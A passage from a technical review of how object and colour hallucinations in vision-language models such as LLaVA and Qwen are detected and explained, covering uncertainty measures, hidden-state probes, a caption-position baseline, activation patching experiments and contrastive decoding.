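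For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC of entropy was 83.2% on the ordinary pictures but 48.4% on the contradictory ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 68.4% to 44.5%. Values below 50% mean the model tended to be slightly more certain when it was wrong. This may be because the language prior favors "yellow" over "blue", so the wrong answer gets the more concentrated probabilities. Semantic entropy also did worse on the contradictory pictures. Sampling more answers doesn't help much if the prior produces the same wrong answer each time.

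Park and colleagues then measured how much of the model's certainty depended on the picture. They identified the image patches that received the most attention during the answer, masked them, and calculated how much the entropy rose:

image information = H(answer | masked image, question) − H(answer | image, question)

Suppose the entropy is 0.2 with the full picture. If it rises to 1.0 when the most relevant part of the picture is masked, the model's certainty came from the picture. If it rises only to 0.25, the model is nearly as certain without that part, which suggests that the language prior produced the answer.

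On the contradictory pictures, image information had an AUROC of 75.2% for LLaVA and 63.0% for Qwen, much better than entropy. On the ordinary pictures, its AUROC was 60.9% and 56.5%, worse than entropy. This is expected, because an answer from the prior is usually correct when the picture shows something typical. The results suggest that a confident error can differ internally from a confident correct answer, but a researcher may have to change the picture to find the difference.

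### Asking about each object again

Asking the model afterwards whether an object is in the image detects hallucinations much better than looking at the probability of the original word. Wang and Lai tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs from MSCOCO and from AMBER, a benchmark with more types of object. P(yes), the probability that the model answers yes when asked, separated hallucinated objects from real ones with an AUROC of 90–95%. Chen and colleagues tested the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the original word on a different set of MSCOCO photographs and found an AUROC of 72.4% for the same LLaVA model and 66.5% for the same Qwen model.

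The two models answered "no" for 44–62% of the objects they had hallucinated. They and two further Qwen models answered "no" for only 1–9% of real objects. The models therefore often have enough information to reject an object that they have just put in a caption.

Wang and Lai tested whether the caption's text had misled the models. They asked their usual question with the picture alone, then with the caption up to the object's name added. Adding the caption raised the share of hallucinations that the models affirmed by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, but the models changed their answer to "yes" for only 14–24% of the hallucinations they had first denied. The preceding text seems to explain some of these errors but not most. Wang and Lai note that adding the caption also changes the format of the conversation, which limits the comparison.

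A more likely reason is that writing a caption and answering a question are different tasks. When a model writes a caption, "refrigerator" only has to be a better continuation than other words. A question about the refrigerator makes the model choose between presence and absence. It also adds tokens, and at those positions the model can compare the word with the picture. A correct "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model already represented the absence when it wrote the caption.

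P(yes) is also a poor absolute measure of how sure a model is. To reject the lowest-scoring 35% of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a cut-off of 75% for LLaVA but 99.99% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A mention with a P(yes) of 99% would therefore be kept for LLaVA but rejected for Qwen.

### Objects the model affirms equally strongly

When asked again about the objects it hallucinated, the model affirms 38–56% of them, so this check misses them. To test whether these differ internally from real objects, Wang and Lai trained a linear classifier on a middle layer's hidden state at the first token of each object's name. The hidden state comes from when the model was writing the caption, before anyone asked about the object.

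They trained the classifier without human labels, using four rough signs of hallucination:

- the hidden state changes little when a grey picture replaces the photograph;
- it is unlike the hidden states for objects mentioned in other captions;
- the model's hidden states have moved away from the main directions of the image tokens since the caption began;
- the logit lens, applied to a late layer just before the word, shows high entropy.

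Wang and Lai ranked the mentions by the sum of these signs. They treated the top 12.5% as hallucinated and the bottom 50% as real, and left out the rest. After training the classifier on these provisional labels, they used its own rankings to revise them and repeated the training ten times. They then combined the classifier's score s with P(yes):

risk = 0.7 · rank(1 − P(yes)) + 0.3 · rank(s)

To test the combination, they grouped LLaVA's mentions on MSCOCO by P(yes), so that the model affirmed or denied the objects in each group about equally strongly. Within these groups, P(yes) alone separated hallucinated from real objects with AUROCs of 50–77%, while the combined score reached 65–86%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the combination raised the range from 49–87% to 60–90%. Since P(yes) varies little within a group, the improvement must come from the hidden states.

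Across four models and two datasets, the classifier alone placed 68–82% of the affirmed hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of mentions, but only 17–29% of the affirmed real objects. A model's hidden states as it writes thus carry information about errors that it doesn't correct when asked.

Over all mentions, the classifier adds much less, because P(yes) already ranks most of them well. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points across the eight model-dataset pairings. The effect was clearer when Wang and Lai used the scores to remove objects while LLaVA was writing captions for 500 photographs. The original captions contained 431 hallucinations. With the cut-off set to reject about 20% of mentions, 210 hallucinations remained and 76 real objects were lost using P(yes) alone, compared with 183 and 50 using the combined score.

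### Whether position explains the hidden-state result

The classifier may succeed partly by using a word's position in the caption. Wang and Lai's four models hallucinated 3–8% of the objects they mentioned in the first third of a caption, compared with 21–41% in the last third. A hidden state can easily carry information about position, and a classifier could use it without any information about the picture.

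Wang and Lai controlled for word position in some of their tests by calculating how well each of the four signs worked within each third of the caption and averaging the results. For LLaVA, the movement away from the image tokens hardly distinguished hallucinated from real objects at similar positions. It worked only when they pooled all positions, so in this model it mainly reflects how late a word comes.

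That sign alone doesn't account for the classifier's performance. Without it, the classifier's AUROC for LLaVA on MSCOCO fell from 90.2% to 87.1%, and the combined score's AUROC fell from 94.9% to 94.3%. But the other signs or the classifier's own earlier rankings could still carry information about position.

Asking again also became less accurate towards the end of captions, but it still worked. Its main error there was rejecting real objects. With one cut-off for the whole caption, it rejected 5–18% of them in the first fifth and 30–50% in the last.

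The comparison between objects with a similar P(yes) pools mentions from all positions. Some of the improvement from 50–77% to 65–86% may therefore come from position rather than information about the object. Grouping the mentions by both P(yes) and position would show how much of the improvement remains.

### A baseline that ignores the picture

Chen and colleagues focused on this problem. They compared seven detectors on captions by six open models: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model described 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. They used CHAIR's word matching to identify hallucinated objects and scored only the first mention of each object.

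Besides NLL and entropy, they tested internal confidence, the logit-lens measure of how strongly the image tokens suggest an object. Two other detectors use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two hidden states point in the same direction. Contextual Lens takes the highest similarity between the word for the object and any image token. GLSim averages the word's similarity to the end of the prompt and its similarity to the image tokens that most strongly suggest the object.

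The remaining two detectors add up attention weights. SVAR, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio, measures the attention from the word to the image. PAS, the Prelim Attention Score, measures the attention from the word to the caption so far:

SVAR = (1/H) · Σ_l Σ_h Σᵢ A(word → image token i)

PAS = (1/H) · Σ_h Σⱼ A(word → earlier caption token j)

H is the number of attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention weights A. SVAR sums over a range of layers l, while PAS uses a single layer. A low SVAR or a high PAS counts as a sign of hallucination, on the theory that a model that relies on its own text relies less on the picture.

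As a baseline, Chen and colleagues used only the position of the object's first token in the caption, which requires no access to the picture, the model or the words. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The two single-model columns show results on MSCOCO, and Objects365 is a second collection of labelled photographs.

| Detector | Average, MSCOCO | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average, Objects365 |
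|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 70.3 | 72.2 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Entropy | 71.9 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Internal confidence | 76.2 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Contextual Lens | 73.2 | 82.3 | 67.4 | 61.8 |
| GLSim | 79.5 | 82.8 | 64.7 | 71.4 |
| SVAR | 81.3 | 81.4 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| PAS | 81.2 | 83.4 | 77.1 | 68.6 |
| Position | 79.7 | 83.2 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| Position ÷ caption length | 80.5 | 84.6 | 74.2 | 66.5 |

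On average, position in the caption came within 1.6 points of the best detector on MSCOCO. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length beat all seven detectors. Position also needs no tuning, while several of the detectors have settings, such as which layers to use, that were tuned on labelled captions for the newer models.

The baseline is weaker in other comparisons. On Objects365, it was more than five points behind GLSim on average, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it reached 56.8%, compared with 71.5% for SVAR. It also looks less competitive on PR-AUC, which puts more weight on finding the hallucinations among many real objects. Its average PR-AUC on MSCOCO was 45.5, compared with 50.4 for SVAR and 21.4 for guessing.

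Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why hallucinations come late in a description. A model may infer further objects from those it has already mentioned, such as a cup from a table and chairs. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognise, for the end. Only the first reason is about language. If the second is right, a late position partly reflects how hard the picture was to interpret.

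### Removing the earlier sentences

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of four detectors (Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS) each had a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with word position. This could happen even if the scores didn't depend directly on position, since a good detector should give higher scores at positions where hallucinations are more common. Chen and colleagues therefore changed a word's position while keeping the word the same.

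They took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the sentences before the one that named the object, and recalculated the detector's score. This moved the object near the start of the caption, but it also removed the content of the earlier sentences. To separate the two effects, they ran a second version that replaced the earlier sentences with uninformative ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This kept the object's position about the same and removed most of the information.

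For SVAR in LLaVA-1.5-13B, deletion lowered the score by 1.00 and replacement lowered it by 0.07, so the loss of information explains 7% of the drop and the change of position explains the other 93%. Position explained 98% of the drop for PAS, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption.

The attention sums follow position so closely partly because the weights a word gives to all earlier tokens add up to 1 in each head. Suppose a model has 256 image tokens and 30 prompt tokens, and every token receives equal attention. After 14 caption tokens, the caption receives 14 ÷ 300, or about 5%, of the attention, and the image receives 85%. After 114, the caption receives 114 ÷ 400, or 28.5%, and the image receives 64%. Real attention is far from equal, but with a longer caption, more tokens still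 share the same total. PAS can therefore rise and SVAR can fall even if the model's use of the picture hasn't changed.

NLL and entropy scores, by contrast, stayed the same or rose when the earlier sentences were removed, making the objects look more likely to be hallucinated. Chen and colleagues suspect that an object's name is less predictable without the sentences that led up to it. The output probabilities don't depend on position the way the attention sums do, but they do depend on how well a word fits the preceding text.

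The percentages are approximate because replacement sentences that mention light or composition still carry some information, and because the method sometimes repeated the same sentence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the detectors also depended less directly on position.

### The same caption with a grey picture

Chen and colleagues replaced each photograph with a plain grey picture but kept the caption and its labels. They then had the model process the existing caption and recalculated all the scores. A detector that measures uncertainty about the photograph should do no better than guessing in this test.

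When LLaVA-1.5-13B was not given the photograph, NLL, entropy and internal confidence fell to chance or below at identifying hallucinations in a description of it. Contextual Lens and GLSim ended up just above chance. SVAR and PAS did about as well as they had with the photograph, so their scores cannot be a measure of what this model saw.

The same was true of SVAR and PAS in the smaller LLaVA and in InstructBLIP, but it isn't true of attention sums in general. The grey picture made SVAR less accurate in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and it made PAS less accurate in InternVL2-8B. In those models, the sums can depend on both position and the picture. Newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect, since SVAR was less sensitive to the picture in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-VL-8B.

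Passing this test is a minimum requirement. NLL depends on the photograph because the photograph changes which words are likely. But a high NLL doesn't necessarily mean that visual evidence is lacking, since an unusual word for a clearly visible object will also have a high NLL.

### Hallucinations that persist without the picture

Chen and colleagues also used the grey picture to sort the hallucinations. They gave the model this picture with the caption up to the hallucinated object and checked which next word it predicted as most likely. If that word was still the hallucinated object, they classed the hallucination as language-based, and otherwise as image-sensitive. The image-sensitive group should contain most of the errors in which the model misread the photograph, but it may also contain some language-driven ones, for example if an empty grey picture disrupts the model's predictions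 in general.

On the language-based hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five detectors that use internal signals beat NLL and entropy by 12 to 24 PR-AUC points. On the image-sensitive hallucinations, NLL and entropy did about as well as the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, they beat all five.

This pattern is partly due to how the researchers divided the hallucinations. If a word is still the most likely one without the photograph, the text strongly supports it, so it will usually have a high probability with the photograph too. NLL and entropy are then low, and the model looks certain. The result is still informative because it identifies errors that output uncertainty can't reliably detect. When the model would have written "refrigerator" without the photograph, its probabilities give little indication that the photograph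 doesn't show one.

Internal confidence is the most interesting of the five detectors here. SVAR and PAS could succeed on language-based hallucinations just by picking up the word's late position. Internal confidence doesn't depend on position, and its accuracy falls to chance without the photograph, yet it also outperformed the output probabilities on these hallucinations. The image tokens must have contained less support for many of these objects than for real ones, even though the model named them with confidence. This is evidence that a lack of visual support can be decodable when the output shows little uncertainty.

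It also makes sense that this advantage disappears on image-sensitive errors. If a blurry shape has produced image tokens that resemble a refrigerator, internal confidence will be high and the detector will miss the error. In Harding's terms, the hidden states would then misrepresent the picture, and there would be no correct internal signal to find. Chen and colleagues predicted that misleading visual features would cause such failures, but didn't examine the features of individual objects to confirm it.

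### Small objects first

If the attention sums depend on position, they should fail when hallucinations come early. Chen and colleagues made hallucinations come early by asking the models to describe the smallest or least noticeable objects first and the prominent ones later. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly scored objects that appeared in both the new and original captions.

LLaVA-1.5-13B now hallucinated much earlier in its captions. Position detected hallucinations no better than NLL and entropy did, and SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance. Internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim did better than both. The attention sums also lost accuracy in the newer models, but not as much. Asking for the most obvious objects first, which is closer to what models do anyway, left position as good a detector as before, with an average AUROC of 80.9%.

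This result also bears on why hallucinations usually come late in a caption. If caption length were the only cause, changing the order of description should not have produced so many hallucinations near the start. The change fits better with the idea that describing small and unclear objects raises the risk of hallucination. However, asking for things that are hard to see may itself encourage a model to invent some, so the experiment doesn't rule out an influence of language.

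In another test outside ordinary captions, Park and colleagues used SVAR to predict wrong answers by four models on four sets of questions about pictures. Its AUROC was below 50% in 10 of the 16 combinations. SVAR was designed for the names of objects in captions, and judging a whole answer is a different task. It may also have failed because short answers offer little variation in position.

### Doubt about the picture and language-driven writing

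The detectors that depend on the picture and those that depend on position don't all find the same hallucinations. Chen and colleagues showed this by combining them, starting with position and adding the others in groups. They trained a simple classifier on the scores for 5,000 photographs and tested it on the usual 5,000. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the PR-AUC rose as follows:

| Scores in the combination | PR-AUC |
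|---|---|
| Position | 51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 61 |
| + internal confidence | 66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position. Internal confidence and the output probabilities each added 5 points, although when used alone they are weaker than the attention sums. The full combination had an AUROC of 89%, 6 points more than position alone. In the three newer models of the main study, SVAR and PAS added substantially to position, while NLL and entropy contributed less than they did for LLaVA.

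At least in LLaVA, some hallucinations come with uncertainty that depends on the picture, while others are confident continuations of the text. Output probabilities detect some hallucinations but miss many, with average AUROCs of 70% for NLL and 72% for entropy. They should detect most of them if every hallucination came with doubt about the picture. The ones they miss are mainly words that the text alone makes likely. But language doesn't seem to produce all hallucinations, because scores that depend on the picture add a great deal to position in LLaVA.

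A model can assign high probability to an object's name even when other information in the model conflicts with it. The image tokens may offer little support for the object, and the model may say the object is absent when asked. Neither conflict is uncertainty in the usual sense, because the model can assign high probability to the name as it writes and to the denial a moment later. A detector based on the word's position could flag the same word without using any of this information, so its success would not be evidence that the model represents that it did not see the object.

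## Whether the internal signal affects the answer

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can decode, researchers have to intervene on its hidden states. Kim and colleagues zeroed LLaVA's absence-aware neurons, but most other researchers have used activation patching.

### A patching experiment, step by step

To patch between a photograph of a kitchen with a refrigerator and an edited copy without it, a researcher asks "Is there a refrigerator?" in three runs:

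1. The donor run uses the photograph with the refrigerator. The model answers "yes", and the researcher saves its hidden states.
2. The receiver run uses the edited copy. The model answers "no".
3. The patched run repeats the receiver run up to a chosen layer. There the researcher replaces the hidden state at one or more tokens with the saved donor state, and the remaining layers continue from the altered states.

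The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the patch changes the answer. A finer measure uses Δ, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, calculate how much of the difference between the two runs a patch transfers:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_receiver) ÷ (Δ_donor − Δ_receiver)

If Δ is 3 in the donor run, −1 in the receiver run and −0.2 in the patched run, R is 0.2. The patch has transferred a fifth of the difference, but the answer is still "no", so the flip rate would not show any effect.

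A patch may leave the answer unchanged because the later layers don't use the patched state, because the donor state contains nothing that favours a different answer, or because the later layers get the receiver's original information from unpatched tokens. A null result is evidence that a signal is unused only if the experiment rules out the last two explanations.

### The true answer in the middle layers

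Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, looked for the correct answer inside models that had answered POPE's adversarial questions wrongly. Zhang applied the logit lens at the last text token to 200 errors from each of three models, and counted an error as containing the correct answer if that answer was the top word in at least one layer of a chosen range. The range covered 13 of LLaVA's 32 layers, 12 of Qwen's 28 and 21 of InternVL3's 28.

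By this standard, 68–91% of the errors contained the true answer. The last column of the table shows how many wrong answers Zhang could correct by patching at the best combination of layer and token.

| Model | Errors containing the true answer | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Corrected by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 148 | 52 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 158 | 42 | 0 of 44 |
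| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 84 | 116 | 1 of 50 |

The patching test took hidden states from questions that the model had answered correctly and inserted them into its processing of questions that it had answered wrongly. Each patch replaced the hidden state at one layer and one token, either the first token of the sequence, the last image token or the last text token. The test used so few pairs that the true success rate at any one combination of layer and token could still be 7–11%. Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer but that this encoding does not drive the final prediction.

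### Mostly missed objects

About two thirds of Zhang's 600 errors on POPE are wrong "no" answers, where the model missed an object in the photograph. The rest are wrong "yes" answers, or object hallucinations. According to the paper, the middle layers favoured the true answer in 95–100% of the wrong "no" answers but in under 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. The headline figure is therefore mostly about missed objects. When LLaVA hallucinated an object, its middle layers almost always favoured "yes" too, so the logit lens rarely shows a correct "no" that the model then failed to output.

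The figure of under 5% fits only LLaVA, where the totals allow for about one hallucination out of 52 in which some middle layer had favoured "no". The paper's counts of error categories imply 18 or 24 such cases out of 42 for Qwen, depending on the run, and 16 of 116 or 56 of 111 for InternVL3. If these counts are right, a fair number of hallucinations in those two models follow the pattern one would expect if a model registered an absence and then answered as if it hadn't. But a case counts if even one layer favoured "no", so a reading that wavered between "yes" and "no" from layer to layer would often include the right answer by chance.

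A simpler explanation for LLaVA's result may be that its middle layers lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. The logit lens would then find the correct answer whenever LLaVA wrongly says "no", but never when it wrongly says "yes". Since 148 of the 200 errors are wrong "no" answers, it would find the correct answer in 74% of errors, close to the 74.5% Zhang found. This explanation is an inference from the counts, and testing it would require knowing how often the middle layers favour "yes" when LLaVA correctly answers "no", which the paper doesn't report.

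Another of Zhang's experiments fits the same explanation. Adding the word scores from layer 12 to LLaVA's final scores corrected most of its wrong "no" answers, including 122 of the 142 in which the middle layers had favoured "yes" and six of the seven in which they had not. It corrected none of the 51 hallucinations. A constant push towards "yes" would have the same effect. Such a lean can't fully explain the results for Qwen and InternVL3, where it would produce rates of only 79% and 42%.

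### Donors that repeat the wrong answer

The patching test has a more basic problem in how Zhang paired the questions. To stop donors from simply transferring their own correct answer, Zhang required each donor to have the opposite true answer from its receiver. But when only two answers are possible, this rule selects donors for which the model gave the same answer it already gives for the receiver.

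Suppose LLaVA wrongly answers "no" when asked about a refrigerator that is in the picture. The true answer is "yes", so the donor has to be a question that LLaVA correctly answered "no", such as whether a beach photograph shows a giraffe. The patch therefore inserts a state from one run that ended in "no" into another that also ended in "no". There is no reason to expect this to produce a "yes", even if the patched state fully determines the answer. The patch also overwrites the middle-layer "yes" whose influence the experiment was supposed to test. We should therefore expect a null result whether or not the model uses that signal.

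A better donor for the missed refrigerator would be an image of the same kitchen with a refrigerator in plain view. To check that the patch doesn't just carry over the answer "yes", the researcher could add a second donor from a question about a different object, to which the model correctly answered "yes". If only the first donor corrected the answer, the patched state would have to contain something about refrigerators.

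### One attention head in InternVL3

Zhang also patched the outputs of single attention heads. In LLaVA, the most effective patch corrected one answer in 32. For Qwen, the paper reports no corrections in 12,600 runs, but its appendix mentions one. The numbers of layers, tokens, heads and pairs it lists also multiply to 100,800, not 12,600. In InternVL3, by contrast, patching head 2 of layer 20 at the last text token corrected 13 of 50 answers.

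On a new sample of 50 pairs, the same patch corrected 16 answers, while patching a different head in the same layer corrected none, so the effect is specific to this head. But replacing the head's output with random noise of the same size corrected seven answers, and setting it to zero corrected five. The patch may therefore work by disrupting the head, which changes some close decisions. It probably doesn't import the right answer, since the donor runs had ended in the same wrong answer as the receiver.

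Zhang found little to connect this head with visual evidence. Its output does not directly favour the words "yes" or "no". The head directs 96% of its attention to its own token and 0.3% to the image.

### Patching the picture's tokens

Replacing many hidden states at once has much larger effects. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour the object was. They replaced hidden states from the recoloured picture with those from the ordinary picture, using the same question for both. They chose the layer using the logit lens, which shows roughly where the pictured colour overtakes the usual one. For each of nine models, they counted how many of 100 answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one.

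| Patched tokens | Answers changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| Whole sequence | 60–84% |

In seven of the nine models, patching only the image tokens changed about as many answers as patching the whole sequence. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it changed 57% of the answers, compared with 82% for the whole sequence, which suggests that the text tokens already held some of the colour information.

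The models must still be getting the colour from the image tokens in layers after the patched one. A patch to the last token alone can therefore have no effect at that layer even when the model uses the picture. Each of Zhang's patches replaced a single token, so nearly all of the picture's information would have stayed in place even with better donors.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also argue that when a model calls a blue banana yellow, it has encoded the blue, but the language prior overrides it in the later layers. Their patching doesn't test this claim, because the donor is a picture of a yellow banana. Patching in its image tokens is much like swapping the pictures, so "yellow" becomes the correct answer, and the patch can only reinforce that answer if the model had already given it. No donor contained the unusual colour, which would also explain why none of the 900 patches changed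 an answer from the usual colour to the one in the original picture.

The researchers studied these failures by reading the models' hidden states. Probes on early layers were about as confident when the model went on to name the usual colour as when it named the pictured one. The distance between the hidden states for the two pictures was also similar in both cases. Weak encoding of the difference therefore probably doesn't explain most of the failures, but the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on particular colours would test more directly whether the models encode the colour itself. Models with a larger gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer tended to succeed more often, as expected, because those scores largely determine the answer.

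### When the information reaches the last token

The model computes the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the picture's information has to reach that token. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced when it arrives in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and one altered to change a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. When asked for the count, the model was right about 138 of the ordinary pictures but only six of the altered ones.

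The researchers trained probes on a separate set of photographs to read counts from the last token's hidden state. They then applied the probes to the altered pictures for which the model had given the usual count. In about half of these cases, at least one middle-layer probe gave the true count a probability above 50%. Choosing the most favourable layer for each picture inflates this figure. Comparing it with how often the probes favoured a wrong count other than the usual one would show by how much.

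Zhou and colleagues then ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced the last token's state with the one from the altered picture, one layer at a time. They measured the change in Δ, the score of the altered count minus the score of the usual one. Patches in layers 4–10 had a negligible effect. A patch just before layer 27 raised Δ by 0.067 on average, while a patch just after it raised Δ by 0.223. Nearly all of the difference came from the layer's attention step.

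At the last layer, the change was 0.301. This is the whole average effect of altering the picture, because replacing the last token's final state reproduces the output of the altered run. It multiplies the odds of the altered count relative to the usual one by only about 1.35 (e^0.301 ≈ 1.35), which fits with the answers rarely changing. Late states carry most of the picture's influence on the answer, but that influence is small in these examples.

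Patches in earlier layers may have had little effect because what the last token gathers at layer 27 replaces or outweighs the patched information. The image tokens keep their states from the ordinary picture, and the last token can read them again in every later layer. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that the model had no use for visual information in the earlier layers. The study is still better evidence than Zhang's that information can be decodable without having much effect, because the donor and receiver pictures had different correct answers and the probes and patches used the same token. Zhou and colleagues found a similar delay in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA model, where changes in the probe readings predicted changes in the output only in the later layers, but they ran the patching test only on the 3-billion-parameter model.

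These results are compatible if the picture's information stays mainly in the image tokens through the middle layers and reaches the last token late. A middle-layer patch would then work on the image tokens but not on the last token, while a late patch would work on the last token.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports part of this transfer in the same Qwen model. The model had to choose a set of cards that met several conditions, such as a budget. The researchers altered a card outside the solution to make it look attractive, and kept 99 four-card puzzles that the model solved in their original form but not after the change. They then patched states from the original puzzle into the altered one, and compared the success rate with that from patching in states from unrelated puzzles.

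At the first layer, patching the image tokens raised the success rate by 96 percentage points, and patching the text tokens did not help. At layer 24, patching the image tokens raised it by 37 points, the text tokens by 36, and the whole prompt by 88. By then, both groups of tokens held information the model needed. At layer 27, even patching the whole prompt rescued only 3% of the answers.

That is the layer where Zhou and colleagues found the jump. Dai and colleagues replaced the layer's output, after its attention step had already used the original states. They also patched only the prompt. The answers in their task are several tokens long, and the later tokens got their information from unpatched states. The tasks are very different, but both results would follow if the model takes much of its information from the prompt at around layers 25 to 27.

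### When the question changes and the picture does not

Patching the last token's state can also flip the answer when the two runs ask different questions. Lietzow and colleagues showed five models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour a strawberry usually is. For each model, they used only examples where it answered both questions correctly. In the second half of the network, swapping the last token's state between the two runs often switched the answer from one colour to the other.

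They then removed the attention heads that contributed most to this switch, less than 5% of all heads. This changed 68–96% of the usual-colour answers to the pictured colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the pictured-colour answers changed. They conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default and need extra computation to answer from stored knowledge.

This is almost the opposite of the common account, in which the language prior is the default and visual evidence has to overcome it. But the two questions ask for different things, so some of these heads may only pass on the instruction to answer about strawberries in general. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies the question and the picture independently. The default may also depend on the property. A new colour covers the whole object, while a third leg is a small detail. Qwen2.5-VL-3B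 kept its original answer for 131 of the 138 animals and other objects it had first counted correctly.

### Attention to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared models' attention with regions people had marked as containing the evidence for an answer. Many of the questions required reading text in documents, receipts or photographs. In their deeper layers, the models attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when they answered incorrectly. The researchers infer that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

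But a model could attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit, just as LLaVA attended to a blurry patch of ground and named a phone in Wang and colleagues' study.

The researchers also darkened the parts of the picture that had received little attention and asked the questions again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points across eight models, so the attention maps evidently pick out useful regions. But the gain doesn't show that the model had already extracted the answer, because the darkened picture is a different input to the vision encoder, and the evidence may be easier to read in it. The largest gain, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, can't be evidence of what that model had perceived, because its pictures were darkened according to Qwen2.5-VL's attention.

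In all these questions, the evidence was somewhere in the picture. But when a model hallucinates a refrigerator, there is no corresponding region it should have attended to.

### Patching hallucinated objects

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used patching to study how models answer questions about absent objects. They gave five models 1,000 adversarial POPE samples each and compared correct "no" answers with hallucinated "yes" answers. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored either the attention or the feed-forward network of one layer to its state from the run without noise.

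They identified a group of components that helped more when the model was right, which they call the visual grounding pathway. Restoring one of these components usually moved the output towards "no" when the model had correctly answered "no", and towards "yes" when it had hallucinated. Some reversal is unavoidable, because in the hallucinated cases the restored states come from a run that ended in the wrong answer. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that these components carry a correct "no" that another part of the model overrides.

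Restoring information from the photograph made the wrong "yes" more likely, which also suggests that the hallucinations don't come from the question alone. The model may have mistaken part of the picture for the object. The information could also be about the whole scene, because a model has to recognise a kitchen before it can expect a refrigerator in it.

The components overlap a great deal. Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, only 32% of the sum of its components' separate effects. If two components each change Δ by 1.0 alone but by only 1.2 together, they supply much of the same information. Changing one component may therefore do nothing because others still supply the original information, which is another reason to be careful with null results.

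A second group of components had more influence when the model hallucinated. Reducing their output to a quarter or half of normal cut hallucinations by 40–76%, while reducing the output of randomly chosen components did not help. Some models lost up to two percentage points of accuracy, so in those models the intervention must have caused more other errors than it prevented hallucinations. These other errors were probably wrong "no" answers.

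These components affect whether a model affirms an absent object. But Liu, Zhong and colleagues selected them by their effect on right and wrong answers, so some may push the model toward "yes" whatever the picture shows. One could test whether a model uses a general record of absence by taking its internal state at the word "giraffe" when it correctly reports that a kitchen has no giraffe, and patching that state into the word "refrigerator" when it hallucinates a refrigerator. The patch would have to turn the wrong "yes" into "no", and a patch from a visible object would have to leave that "yes" unchanged. The researcher would also need to check that the patched state doesn't just carry over the word "giraffe" or a "no" answer the model has already formed.

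## Attempts to make the answer follow the internal signal

If a model's hidden states register missing evidence but its answer doesn't reflect this, making the answer depend on those states should reduce hallucination. Several groups have tried this, either while the model writes or through further training. Success is hard to interpret, because an intervention may only make the model name fewer objects or answer "no" more often. For example, when Kim and colleagues let a classifier override LLaVA's answers, accuracy fell on objects that were present. A classifier also learns from labels that the model never had, so it may add knowledge that the model lacked.

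### Contrastive decoding

The best-known early method doesn't try to read an internal record at all. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran the model twice for each word, once with the picture and once with a copy obscured by random noise. If ℓ is a word's score before softmax, the new probabilities are

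p(w) = softmax[(1 + α) · ℓ(w | picture) − α · ℓ(w | noisy picture)]

The noisy run is meant to show which answers the model gives high probability when it has little visual evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a black banana, adding noise made "black" less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely. Suppose "yellow" scores 0.5 higher than "black" with the original picture and 2.5 higher with the noisy one. With α = 1, the value used in the paper, the method doubles the original gap and subtracts the noisy one. This gives 2 · 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5, so "black" now scores higher than "yellow".

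If the noisy run reflects only the language prior, the prior contributes 2.5 to the gap and the picture contributes −2.0. The formula leaves the 2.5 in place and doubles the −2.0, so the picture now outweighs the prior.

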